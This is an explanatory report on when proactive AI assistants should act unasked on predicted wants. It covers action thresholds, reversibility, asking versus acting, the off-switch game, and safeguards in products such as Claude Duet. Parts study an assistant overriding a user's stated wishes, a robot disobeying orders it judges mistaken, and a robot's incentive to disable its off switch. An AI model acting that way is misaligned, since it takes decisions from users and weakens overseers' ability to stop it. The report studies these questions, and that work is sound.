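# When should an assistant act on what it predicts you will want later?

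## What does it mean to act on what someone will want later?

An AI assistant is software that does tasks on a person's behalf, such as answering email, keeping a calendar or paying bills. For most of their history, assistants have waited for a request. A proactive assistant also starts work that nobody has asked for. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that aims to meet a user's needs without an explicit request. Consumer products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot already have the access this requires, since they can read a user's emails and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

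To anticipate a need, an assistant must predict what the person will want later, and that prediction may conflict with what the person has said. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies how to balance users' short-term wishes with their long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in designing these systems.

In this report, a stated wish is what the person has said they want, in a request, a refusal or an instruction. A standing instruction is a stated wish that the person intends to apply on later occasions, such as "always ask before you book". A predicted want is what the assistant expects the person to want later. An assistant overrides someone when it acts against their present stated wish because of a predicted want or an earlier instruction.

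Predicting what someone will want later differs from interpreting what they want now. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and would probably like several. The assistant is guessing what the user wants now, and it can find out by asking. Asking helps much less when the assistant is predicting what the user will want next March, because the user is guessing too.

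### Three cases

A freelance designer finishes a job on Monday and hasn't billed for it by Thursday. The assistant, which can see the calendar and the accounts, predicts that the designer will want an invoice and drafts one. This doesn't contradict anything the designer has said, because the designer hasn't mentioned an invoice. But that silence doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The designer may have forgotten to bill, done the job as a favour, or decided to wait for the new tax year.

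Whether the assistant is taking initiative depends on what the designer asked for. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines an action as proactive only relative to an instruction, when it introduces something that the instruction does not entail. Drafting the invoice is therefore proactive if the designer asked only for help with the calendar, but not if the designer once asked for an invoice after every job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires the assistant to keep to a scope agreed with the user, even when a step outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest. For instance, it may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but it may not message the colleague on its own initiative.

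In the second case, a user dictates a furious resignation email at midnight, after an argument with a manager, and orders the assistant to send it. The assistant expects the user to regret it by morning. What the user says they want now conflicts with what the assistant predicts they will want later. The assistant would be overriding the user if it held the email back, but not if it asked whether to send it now or at eight in the morning and then did as the user said.

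Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature that Google (2008) described on its student blog, came close to this. After the user clicked "send", it set them a few simple maths problems, by default only late at night on weekends. It differs from the midnight case in two ways. The user had switched it on beforehand, so they had chosen the delay themselves. It also made no prediction about any particular email, and anyone who could solve the problems could send theirs. The assistant in the midnight case has only its prediction to go on. The user may be grateful the next morning, but such later approval, meaning the person's judgement after the event that the action was right, comes too late to guide the decision.

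In the third case, a user asks the assistant in January to keep them from gambling, then in March orders it to deposit £200 with a betting site. This case is difficult even without any prediction, because the same user has stated two conflicting wishes. The assistant must decide whether the earlier one, a standing instruction, still binds it.

Two sets of rules give opposite answers. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts if both have the same level of authority, so the March instruction applies. Under GAMSTOP's *Terms of Use* (2025), the January one does. GAMSTOP is a free scheme that excludes people, at their own request, from every licensed online gambling business in Great Britain. The person chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years and cannot lift the exclusion before it ends, so someone who registers in January stays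 excluded until July at the earliest. To lift the exclusion then, they have to telephone and wait at least another 24 hours.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two sets of rules govern different things. To join GAMSTOP, people must accept terms that state, in capital letters, that they cannot leave early. A user who types "keep me from gambling" to an assistant may want a block they can't undo, or just some encouragement. GAMSTOP also forbids people to register anyone else without legal authority, such as a power of attorney. Without that authority, a husband cannot start an exclusion for his wife, however accurately he predicts that she will regret her betting.

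The medical version of the January request is the self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, which asks others to overrule the writer's later refusal of treatment. It is a type of psychiatric advance directive, a document in which people state, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. Doctors can at least check whether the patient still has decision-making capacity, the legal and clinical standard for being able to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The angry employee and the gambler would normally meet that standard, so it gives an assistant little help with either.

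Standing instructions also tend to apply in situations the user didn't have in mind when giving them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested language models on twenty choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When the models' memory held nothing relevant, they almost never made the choice for the user (0 to 3% of answers). When it held a preference for short answers, the Gemini model named one option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, the DeepSeek model in 33%, and the Luna model in only 3%. A user who asks for short answers has not asked the assistant to choose their insurance. The January request raises a milder form of the same doubt, because it may or may not cover a £2 office sweepstake.

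### Why a prediction can differ from a stated wish

There are at least three reasons an assistant might expect a person to later want something other than what they say they want now. The assistant may know a fact that the person doesn't, the person's self-control may be about to fail, or the person's values may change later. An argument that justifies acting for one of these reasons may not justify acting for the others.

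A prediction about what someone will want later may rest on a fact they do not yet know. Suppose a user wants to resign at midnight because they hate their manager, and an unread message in their inbox says the manager is leaving on Friday. The user's picture of the world is incomplete, but their aims are not in dispute. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models such people by separating their preferences from their beliefs. It treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in, and that can be wrong while their preferences stay the same. The assistant can test a prediction that rests on a missing fact by telling the user the fact and seeing whether the wish changes. If the user reads the news and still wants to resign, the prediction was wrong. An argument for overriding the user therefore has to start with a reason why the assistant cannot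 pass the fact on in time.

Self-control problems are different because informing the person may change nothing. Present bias is economists' term for the extra weight people give to immediate costs and rewards, which leads them to reverse their plans when the time comes. A common model is hyperbolic discounting. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example that people will pay more to avoid a one-day delay that starts today than one that starts a year from now. In the simplest version of the model, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

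Suppose k is 1, an evening's betting is worth 10 to the gambler, and keeping the money is worth 15, felt a day later. Ten days ahead, betting is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and keeping the money is worth 15/12, or 1.25, so the gambler plans to keep the money. On the evening itself, the values are 10 and 7.5, and the gambler bets. The gambler's information and tastes have not changed. With exponential discounting, where each day of delay shrinks every reward by the same fraction, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, and the gambler would keep to the plan.

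Some people foresee the reversal and plan around it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* contrasts two walkers whose short route leads past a donut shop. The naive walker takes it, expecting to resist, but stops for a donut, while the sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The person making the January request seems to be doing the same thing as the sophisticated walker, using an assistant instead of a detour. The assistant may be better than the person at sticking to the plan because, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out, it can commit to a plan and carry it out, provided the person cannot switch it off.

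The argument for acting on this ground appeals to the person's own plan. But there must also be a reason to treat the valuation made from ten days away as authoritative, and the formula doesn't provide one, since both valuations are the gambler's own. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible role for a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another's interests, in correcting such inconsistencies, but that role is advisory.

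A change of values is harder still. Suppose a user calmly decides to leave a well-paid job for charity work, and the assistant predicts, from the histories of similar people, that in five years the user will care more about money and wish they had stayed. The user has the facts. They may believe the forecast completely and resign anyway, perhaps thinking that the person it describes has lost their way. To act on the forecast, the assistant would need an argument that the later values deserve more weight than the present ones, or at least some weight against them. It would also have to account for its own influence, since the user's later values depend partly on what it does. An AI system that gains reward by changing what people want has an influence incentive, and the user's eventual agreement is then weaker evidence that the prediction was good.

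An assistant might predict an 80% chance that someone will regret sending a resignation email. The person could regret it because they were missing a fact, because they wrote it in anger, or because their values will change. Each of these would support a different argument for acting on the prediction, and the assistant can't tell from the probability alone which one applies.

### How far to go, and whether anyone can undo it

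Intervention depth is how far an assistant goes unasked. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels, and the forgotten invoice can illustrate them all:

- *Prepare*: the assistant drafts the invoice and leaves it in a folder, without showing it to anyone.
- *Suggest*: it shows the designer the draft and asks whether to send it.
- *Execute*: it sends the invoice to the client without asking for confirmation.

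The right depth can vary by task for the same person. A developer may let an agent edit test code freely but still want to review every change to the application. *Proactive Service Agents* uses a slightly different scale (stay silent, ask, assist, act), which usefully makes the assistant consider staying silent.

People seem to care about depth, meaning how much an assistant does without asking, separately from results. Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants logs of a simulated week with an assistant. In one scenario, a language student tells the assistant, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a sensible 15-minute session in a free slot without asking, and reports it afterward. A standing instruction like this can make an otherwise harmless action an override of the user's wishes. Across the logs, trust on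 a five-point scale fell by an average of 1.86 points when the assistant went from respecting the user's preferred depth to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back. The participants were reading about someone else's calendar, so the size of the effect in daily life is uncertain.

An assistant's predictions will sometimes be wrong, and the harm from acting on a wrong one depends on how much the person can undo. Reversibility therefore affects the action threshold, which is the probability of being right above which acting has a higher expected value than the alternative. An assistant can use such a threshold only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its predictions prove right.

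*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and assigns each a default policy. The table applies these classes to the designer's assistant.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the calendar to see that the job is done | Act |
| Restorable | The assistant can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Saving a draft invoice in a private folder | Act, then notify |
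| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to the accounts | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing will do it | Emailing the invoice to the client | Never act without explicit authorisation |

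Carrying out an action is usually harder to reverse than suggesting one, but there are exceptions. If an assistant archives an old newsletter, anyone can undo it. If a suggestion pops up on a shared screen during a meeting, the information it reveals can't be taken back.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit, and then restored the saved original. This erased the later edit in all eight trials. It also isn't always clear which class an action belongs to. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools with AI help, the ratings matched the project's own draft labels for 75 and were more severe for 67.

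Sent messages illustrate the difficulty. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message, because no one can make the reader forget it. But *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts an erroneous notification as compensatable if a cancellation can follow it. A retraction in the morning might save the angry employee's job, but the manager will still have read the email.

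Holding the email until eight looks much easier to reverse, since the user can still send it then. But a notice period may run from the date of the email, and a user who went to bed believing they had resigned may have already told their family.

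## How sure must an assistant be before it acts unasked?

The action threshold depends on both the harm a wrong guess would do and the good a right guess would do. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, combined the two in a simple rule. He began with four outcomes: the user either wants a particular action or doesn't, and the assistant either takes it or doesn't.

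| | The user wants it | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | Help arrives | An unwanted action |
| The assistant does nothing | A missed chance to help | Nothing happens, as it should |

Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for the user. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is p times the utility of "help arrives" plus (1 − p) times the utility of "an unwanted action". The expected utility of doing nothing is calculated the same way from the two outcomes in the bottom row.

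Let B be the gain from a wanted action, which is the difference between help arriving and a missed chance. Let C be the loss from an unwanted action, which is the difference between nothing happening and an unwanted action. Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C more than doing nothing. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C, the harm done by an unwanted action, to B, the benefit of a wanted one. If they are equal, the assistant should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want the action. If C is nine times B, the assistant must be more than 90% sure. The threshold for the same action can change during the day. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that a missed chance does more harm when the user is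 in a hurry, which lowers it.

The rule covers whether acting is likely to benefit the user, not whether the assistant has permission. *Proactive Service Agents* keeps permissions in a ledger that only a verified event, such as the user's consent, can change. It excludes unauthorised actions before comparing the rest. So an assistant that is 99% sure its user would approve of a purchase still cannot make it without permission.

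### LookOut and the option of asking

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit or save. If it couldn't find a specific time, it showed the most likely day, week or month.

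LookOut could also ask first. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment. Compared with acting, asking usually does less harm when the user doesn't want help and less good when they do. This creates two thresholds, a lower one for asking and a higher one for acting. Users could set the utilities or enter the two thresholds directly.

LookOut's mistakes were cheap, since the user still had to save the appointment. An assistant that spends money needs to be more careful.

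### Rebooking a flight

Suppose a user's train to the airport is running late, and the assistant predicts that they will want a seat on a later flight. The user has authorised it to buy tickets, and the fare goes up in an hour. If the user wants the seat, buying it now saves them £60, so B = 60. But they may have no use for the ticket, because they have left the train for a taxi or decided to stay another night.

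If the ticket is non-refundable, the mistake costs £240, and the action threshold is 240/300, or 0.80. If it is refundable, cancelling costs £15, and the threshold is 15/75, or 0.20. When its only alternative is to do nothing, an assistant that is 50% sure should therefore buy the ticket only if it is refundable.

Now suppose that the assistant can ask first, that asking takes £5 worth of the user's time and attention, and that the user answers correctly before the fare rises. The assistant then buys the ticket only if the user wants it, so asking is worth £(60p − 5) on average. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 5/60, or about 0.08. It is better than buying without asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)C, is more than £5. This is true when p is below about 0.98 for the non-refundable ticket and below about 0.67 for the refundable one.

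Being able to ask makes a large difference. At 90% confidence, buying the non-refundable ticket is worth £30 more than doing nothing, and asking is worth £49 more, so asking is better even though buying comfortably passes the original test.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. Asking whether the user prefers an aisle seat would tell the assistant more about them, but it wouldn't help it decide whether to buy the ticket. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea in a benchmark called Ask2Decide, where an AI agent must plan from incomplete records and can ask a simulated operator for the missing facts. An optimisation program calculates how much worse the plan would be without each fact, so whether a question was worth asking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

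In decision theory, an answer's value of information is how much it is expected to improve a decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate this value and ask a question only when the value outweighed the burden of asking. The tests in *Value of Information* included Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

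One of those alternatives was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed level. This could work well, but the best level changed with the circumstances. In a test that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it was 0.9 when each question carried a penalty of 0.01 and 0.5 when the penalty was 0.10. Dong and colleagues' own method did poorly when the penalty was high. At 0.20, the highest they tested, their method scored −0.96 while never asking scored 0, so it was still asking questions whose benefit didn't justify the penalty.

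Sometimes it is better to act and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that compares this option with asking first. The researchers tested it on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications overall than the other methods, counting the corrections. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort. They suggest that the models spent the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on checking whether they had understood the question.

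The refundable ticket allows this kind of correction, for £15. But if the refund period ends before the user notices the purchase, the mistake costs £240, and the assistant should have used the higher threshold.

### What overconfidence costs

These calculations are reliable only if the assistant's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99 and the ticket is non-refundable. It calculates that buying is worth £57 and asking about £54, so it buys. If the true probability is 0.85, buying is actually worth 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 240, or £15, and asking is worth £46. The assistant's overconfidence has then cost the user £31 on average.

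The opposite mistake is much cheaper. An assistant that estimates 0.85 when the true probability is 0.99 asks an unnecessary question, which costs the user £2.60 on average. With the refundable ticket, estimating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.85 does no harm, because buying without asking is the best choice at either probability.

Calibration matters most when a mistake would do serious harm and the assistant is nearly certain. It also varies between tasks. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably well calibrated at guessing animals but less so at medical diagnosis.

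### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

The same arithmetic explains when a machine has reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows U, but the robot has only a range of estimates.

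A rational human allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's estimates. If the robot decides alone, it acts when its average estimate is positive and stops otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring to the human is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It falls to zero when the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision then can't improve on the robot's own.

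In the flight example, U is £60 if the user wants the non-refundable ticket and −£240 if they don't. At p = 0.85, the value of deferring is £51 − £15, or £36. Subtracting the £5 cost of the question leaves the £31 that the overconfident assistant lost. At the assistant's own estimate of 0.99, deferring appears to be worth only £2.40, so the question doesn't seem worth asking. Deferring is most valuable, at £48, when p is at the action threshold of 0.80, where buying and doing nothing have the same expected value.

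An assistant can be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to defer but produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. In their simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the human. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A personal assistant that can read the user's emails and calendar has such sources.

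### When the person can't answer, or answers badly

The user on the late train may be in a tunnel and unable to reply. The assistant can still send a question, wait until just before the fare rises, and decide alone if it has heard nothing. At p = 0.85, an answer about the non-refundable ticket is worth £36 and the question costs £5, so the question is worth sending if the chance of a reply in time is above about 14%. This assumes that waiting carries no risk, which is not true if the last seats are selling.

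If the user doesn't answer, the assistant must again choose between acting and doing nothing, and the 0.80 threshold applies. LookOut treated silence as a refusal. It waited for an answer, longer if the user was more likely to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was a sensible default for a calendar, which the user could easily open later. With the flight, the same default gives up a likely saving of £60.

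A person who is asked can also give the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

In less extreme cases, whether the assistant should ask depends on how reliable the person is compared with the assistant. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the off-switch game to two probabilities, one for what the person prefers and one for whether they choose rationally. To treat the flight example similarly, suppose the user gives the right answer with probability q and the assistant always follows it. The more confident the assistant is, the more reliable the user has to be for asking to be better than acting unasked. At p = 0.85, asking about the non-refundable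 ticket beats buying it unasked if q is above about 0.64. At p = 0.95, q must be above about 0.90.

This result is uncomfortable because an overconfident assistant will also conclude that it has little to learn from the user. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

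The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows the value of the action. When that value depends on what the user will want later, the user can only predict it, and the assistant can't assume that its own prediction is better.

### When obedience costs value

So far the assistant has followed whatever answer it got. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what happens if it doesn't have to. In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. The human has fixed preferences but makes mistakes, though serious mistakes are less likely than trivial ones. The robot tries to infer the preferences from the orders. An assistant that books flights, for example, might learn how much weight the user gives to price, arrival time and legroom.

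If the robot's model of the human is right, the best policy does better on average than always obeying, unless the human is perfectly rational, in which case the two are equally good. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, when it recognises an order as a mistake and does what the human would have preferred. The more mistakes the human makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to appear, because error-prone orders are also poorer evidence of what the human wants.

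The result changes if the robot has the wrong list of things the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose lists were too long or too short. Robots with irrelevant items on their lists obeyed more than they would have with the right list, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose lists left something out obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

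Suppose an assistant knows what price and arrival time a user prefers, but not that they want to travel with their sister. The user asks for a more expensive, later flight to join her. This looks like a mistake to the assistant, and the better it has learned the user's other preferences, the more confident it will be in "correcting" the choice.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect this problem. The robot obeys every order at first (ten orders in their simulation) and checks, for each one, whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If many orders fail this check, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than the original when something was missing and just as well when nothing was.

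The test depends on how the robot learns. It works for a robot that adopts whichever preferences best fit the orders, because that robot will follow its first order if some preferences in its model can explain that order. The robot also makes the same choices even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is. The policy that is best when the model is right has neither property.

The paper concludes that robots should eventually use judgement about which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This gives only limited support for overriding a user, because the human's preferences never change in the paper's model and the robot disobeys only to correct mistaken orders. The robot also learns from many similar orders, whereas few people make a decision like resigning often enough for an assistant to learn when they mean it.

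### The cost of interrupting

The £5 price of a question was an assumption, and the right figure depends on what the user is doing. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), which covers research on short prompts sent by message, describes how the user has to read the prompt, decide what to do about it, and then find their way back into the task they left. Prompts at a natural break in a task seem less disruptive.

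If the user is giving a presentation, a question might cost £40. The table shows how this changes the assistant's best choice, again assuming the user answers correctly.

| Ticket | Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | £5 | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| Non-refundable | £40 | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| Refundable | £5 | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
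| Refundable | £40 | Below 0.20 | Never | Above 0.20 |

When a question would be more disruptive, the assistant should ask less, but that can mean acting without permission rather than holding back. If it is 85% confident that the user will want the non-refundable ticket, it should ask first when the user is free but buy without asking when they are presenting. An assistant that overestimates how much people mind questions will therefore spend their money too readily. If the presentation ends before the fare rises, the assistant can wait until it ends to ask, which may be better than any choice in the table.

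LookOut delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading a message. To set the delay, Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they opened their calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. Later work at Microsoft tried to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* describes models that infer this from computer activity, sound, camera images and the user's calendar.

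An assistant can also make its interruptions smaller. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a voice agent that spoke up in group discussions of research papers when it detected a problem. In some parts of the study, the agent raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 when it spoke without asking to 4.70 when it raised a hand. But the hand-raising always came second, so some of the increase may have come from participants getting used to the agent.

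Waiting can also make help less useful. Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, studied whether AI models could detect from headset recordings when someone had finished one step of a physical task, such as making a badge, and was ready for the next instruction. Instructions that come too early can cause confusion and errors, while late ones waste time. The researchers therefore scored the models on how much time they would save, with a strict penalty for speaking too soon. In terms of the threshold, B shrinks as the assistant waits, but p may rise as it sees more evidence.

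Recent designs often adopt the rule without supplying the numbers it requires. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for the memory of personal agents, sends a reminder only if a task is unfinished, its deadline is near, and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption to the user. It gives no numbers for either the value or the disruption.

An's survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, traces part of this gap to two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group analyzed in detail how interruptions burden people, but the assistants it had could do little. The other group, working since 2024, has capable assistants but has studied only parts of that burden, such as false alarms or mental effort.

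An thinks measurement is the larger obstacle. A health app can randomly send or withhold a prompt and record what the user does soon afterwards, such as whether they go for a walk. Developers of general assistants have no comparable agreed measure of whether an interruption was worthwhile, so they have nothing reliable to train the assistants on.

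## How do current assistants decide to act, and how often are they right?

By the end of October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering a personal agent that keeps working between requests. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) presents them as rivals for a place in people's daily routines. Fortune reported on 22 October that more than 10 million people had used Meta's agent, Muse, by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's count. It also reported that demand was so high he had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, which suggests that people are using Muse to buy things.

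### What the agents do unasked, and where they stop

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

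When the user isn't talking to it, a dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*), so a dot can search an inbox in the background but can't send anything from it. One of OpenAI's examples is almost the same as the designer's forgotten invoice. An early tester's dot noticed that he hadn't billed a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The dot went as far as *suggest* unasked but needed his approval to go further.

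*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots from Pro to Plus subscribers and let dots sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. Plus users in the US also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is still experimental. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced a research preview on 21 October, with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the US. Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's apps. It also watches incoming messages and is meant to speak up only when something needs attention, according to Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, sets out where it has to stop:

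| Rule | Actions it covers |
|---|---|
| Ask first | Sending potentially sensitive messages, deleting information |
| Ask first, every time | Making payments, creating accounts |
| Never, even with approval | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, getting into someone else's account |

The same rules apply to routines that run in the background. When Duet asks the user about an action, it shows the action and its content, including who would receive it. It also refuses to share passwords or full card numbers, even if the user tells it to. Anthropic applies this rule to everyone, so it doesn't depend on predicting what a particular user will want.

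Unlike an action threshold, these limits depend on the kind of action rather than the assistant's confidence, much like Waghmare and Sufi's classes of reversibility. A fixed rule loses some of the benefit when the assistant's prediction is right, but it works even if the assistant's confidence is badly calibrated, and the user can learn what to expect.

The drawback is that the assistant asks a lot of questions. Anthropic told users that "approval fatigue is a serious issue", because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them. This weakens the case for asking. In the flight example, a user who approves everything ends up with the same tickets as if the assistant had never asked, and has also spent time and attention answering.

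Duet's second safeguard doesn't rely on the user's attention. An automated check, separate from the model doing the task, assesses whether each action matches what the user intended. This keeps instructions hidden in a web page from making the agent exceed its limits. But the check has to infer the user's intention, so it can be wrong too.

Requiring approval also doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. Dotson notes that the preview version may misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent. If the morning brief leaves out an important message, Duet has taken no action that needs approval, and the user may not find out until later.

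### From observation to action

Most designs for proactive assistants follow roughly the same steps, though some combine two or three of them in a single call to a language model.

An assistant first has to observe its user. Dots and Duet read the apps their users connect, while research systems often monitor the screen. In *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), volunteers let software take a screenshot every second and record the active application and window title.

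The assistant then infers what the person needs by working out their goals, deadlines and preferences from these records and looking for something missing. Oh and colleagues recommend separating observed facts from guesses. For example, if a designer has told the assistant to invoice after every job, that instruction is a fact, but the assistant is guessing if it concludes that the designer is too busy to remember the latest invoice. It should revise that guess when new evidence arrives.

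The assistant next decides whether to help and when. A user's request, an outside event such as an email, or the assistant's own periodic review can prompt this decision. The assistant can do the work well before presenting it, for instance by drafting the invoice at midnight, when the designer doesn't need the computer, and showing it at breakfast. It should do nothing if the help is no longer needed, perhaps because the designer has already sent a bill from their phone.

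If the assistant goes ahead, it must choose an intervention depth. It can base this choice on what the user has said about this kind of task and how they have reacted before. It then learns from the user's response. In Oh and colleagues' example, the developer who let an agent edit test code starts to review those edits after repeated errors. The agent should take this as a sign of reduced trust and do less on its own. Other responses are harder to interpret. A user who ignores a suggestion may not want it, or may have been in a meeting when it appeared.

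The decision to stay silent gets less attention than the others, but a product can fail by getting it wrong. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip introduced in Office 97, became notorious for offering help with letters to people who didn't want any, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. Anthropic clearly had the same worry about Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* says, "An annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one." Claude Tag reads all the messages in a channel to judge whether to join in unprompted, and it should not respond to most of them.

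### A language model or a small trigger?

Claude Tag uses a language model to decide when to speak. This approach is flexible but takes a lot of compute, because the model has to read the recent history every time, even when it stays silent. One published desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds.

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller model for this job. It represents the user's activity as a graph. The nodes are events, such as file edits or web searches, and the files, applications and web pages involved. Each event is linked to the things it involves and to the next event. If the designer opens the same spreadsheet four times, all four events link to one spreadsheet node. A language model reading a written log would have to infer that the four mentions refer to the same file.

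The small model passes information along these links and simultaneously outputs the probability that the current event calls for help and a relevance score for each file or page. If the probability is at least 0.5, a full language model uses the history and the scored list to write a suggestion.

The researchers compared this trigger with eight others on a public benchmark of desktop activity. They measured each trigger's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to an event where help was needed than to one where it wasn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

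| Trigger | AUC | Time per check, server | Time per check, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms | 14 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writes a suggestion first | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |

The last model in the table writes a suggestion for every event and counts as silent only when the suggestion is blank. It was by far the slowest and hardly better than guessing.

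Adding the graph model improved the suggestions of all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues tested. Without it, Qwen3-8B caught 99% of the opportunities to help, but only because it almost always suggested something, and just 15% of its suggestions were good. With it, the model caught 97% of the opportunities, and 57% of its suggestions were good. Some stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4 improved by 3 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines these two measures, compared with 46 points for Qwen3-8B.

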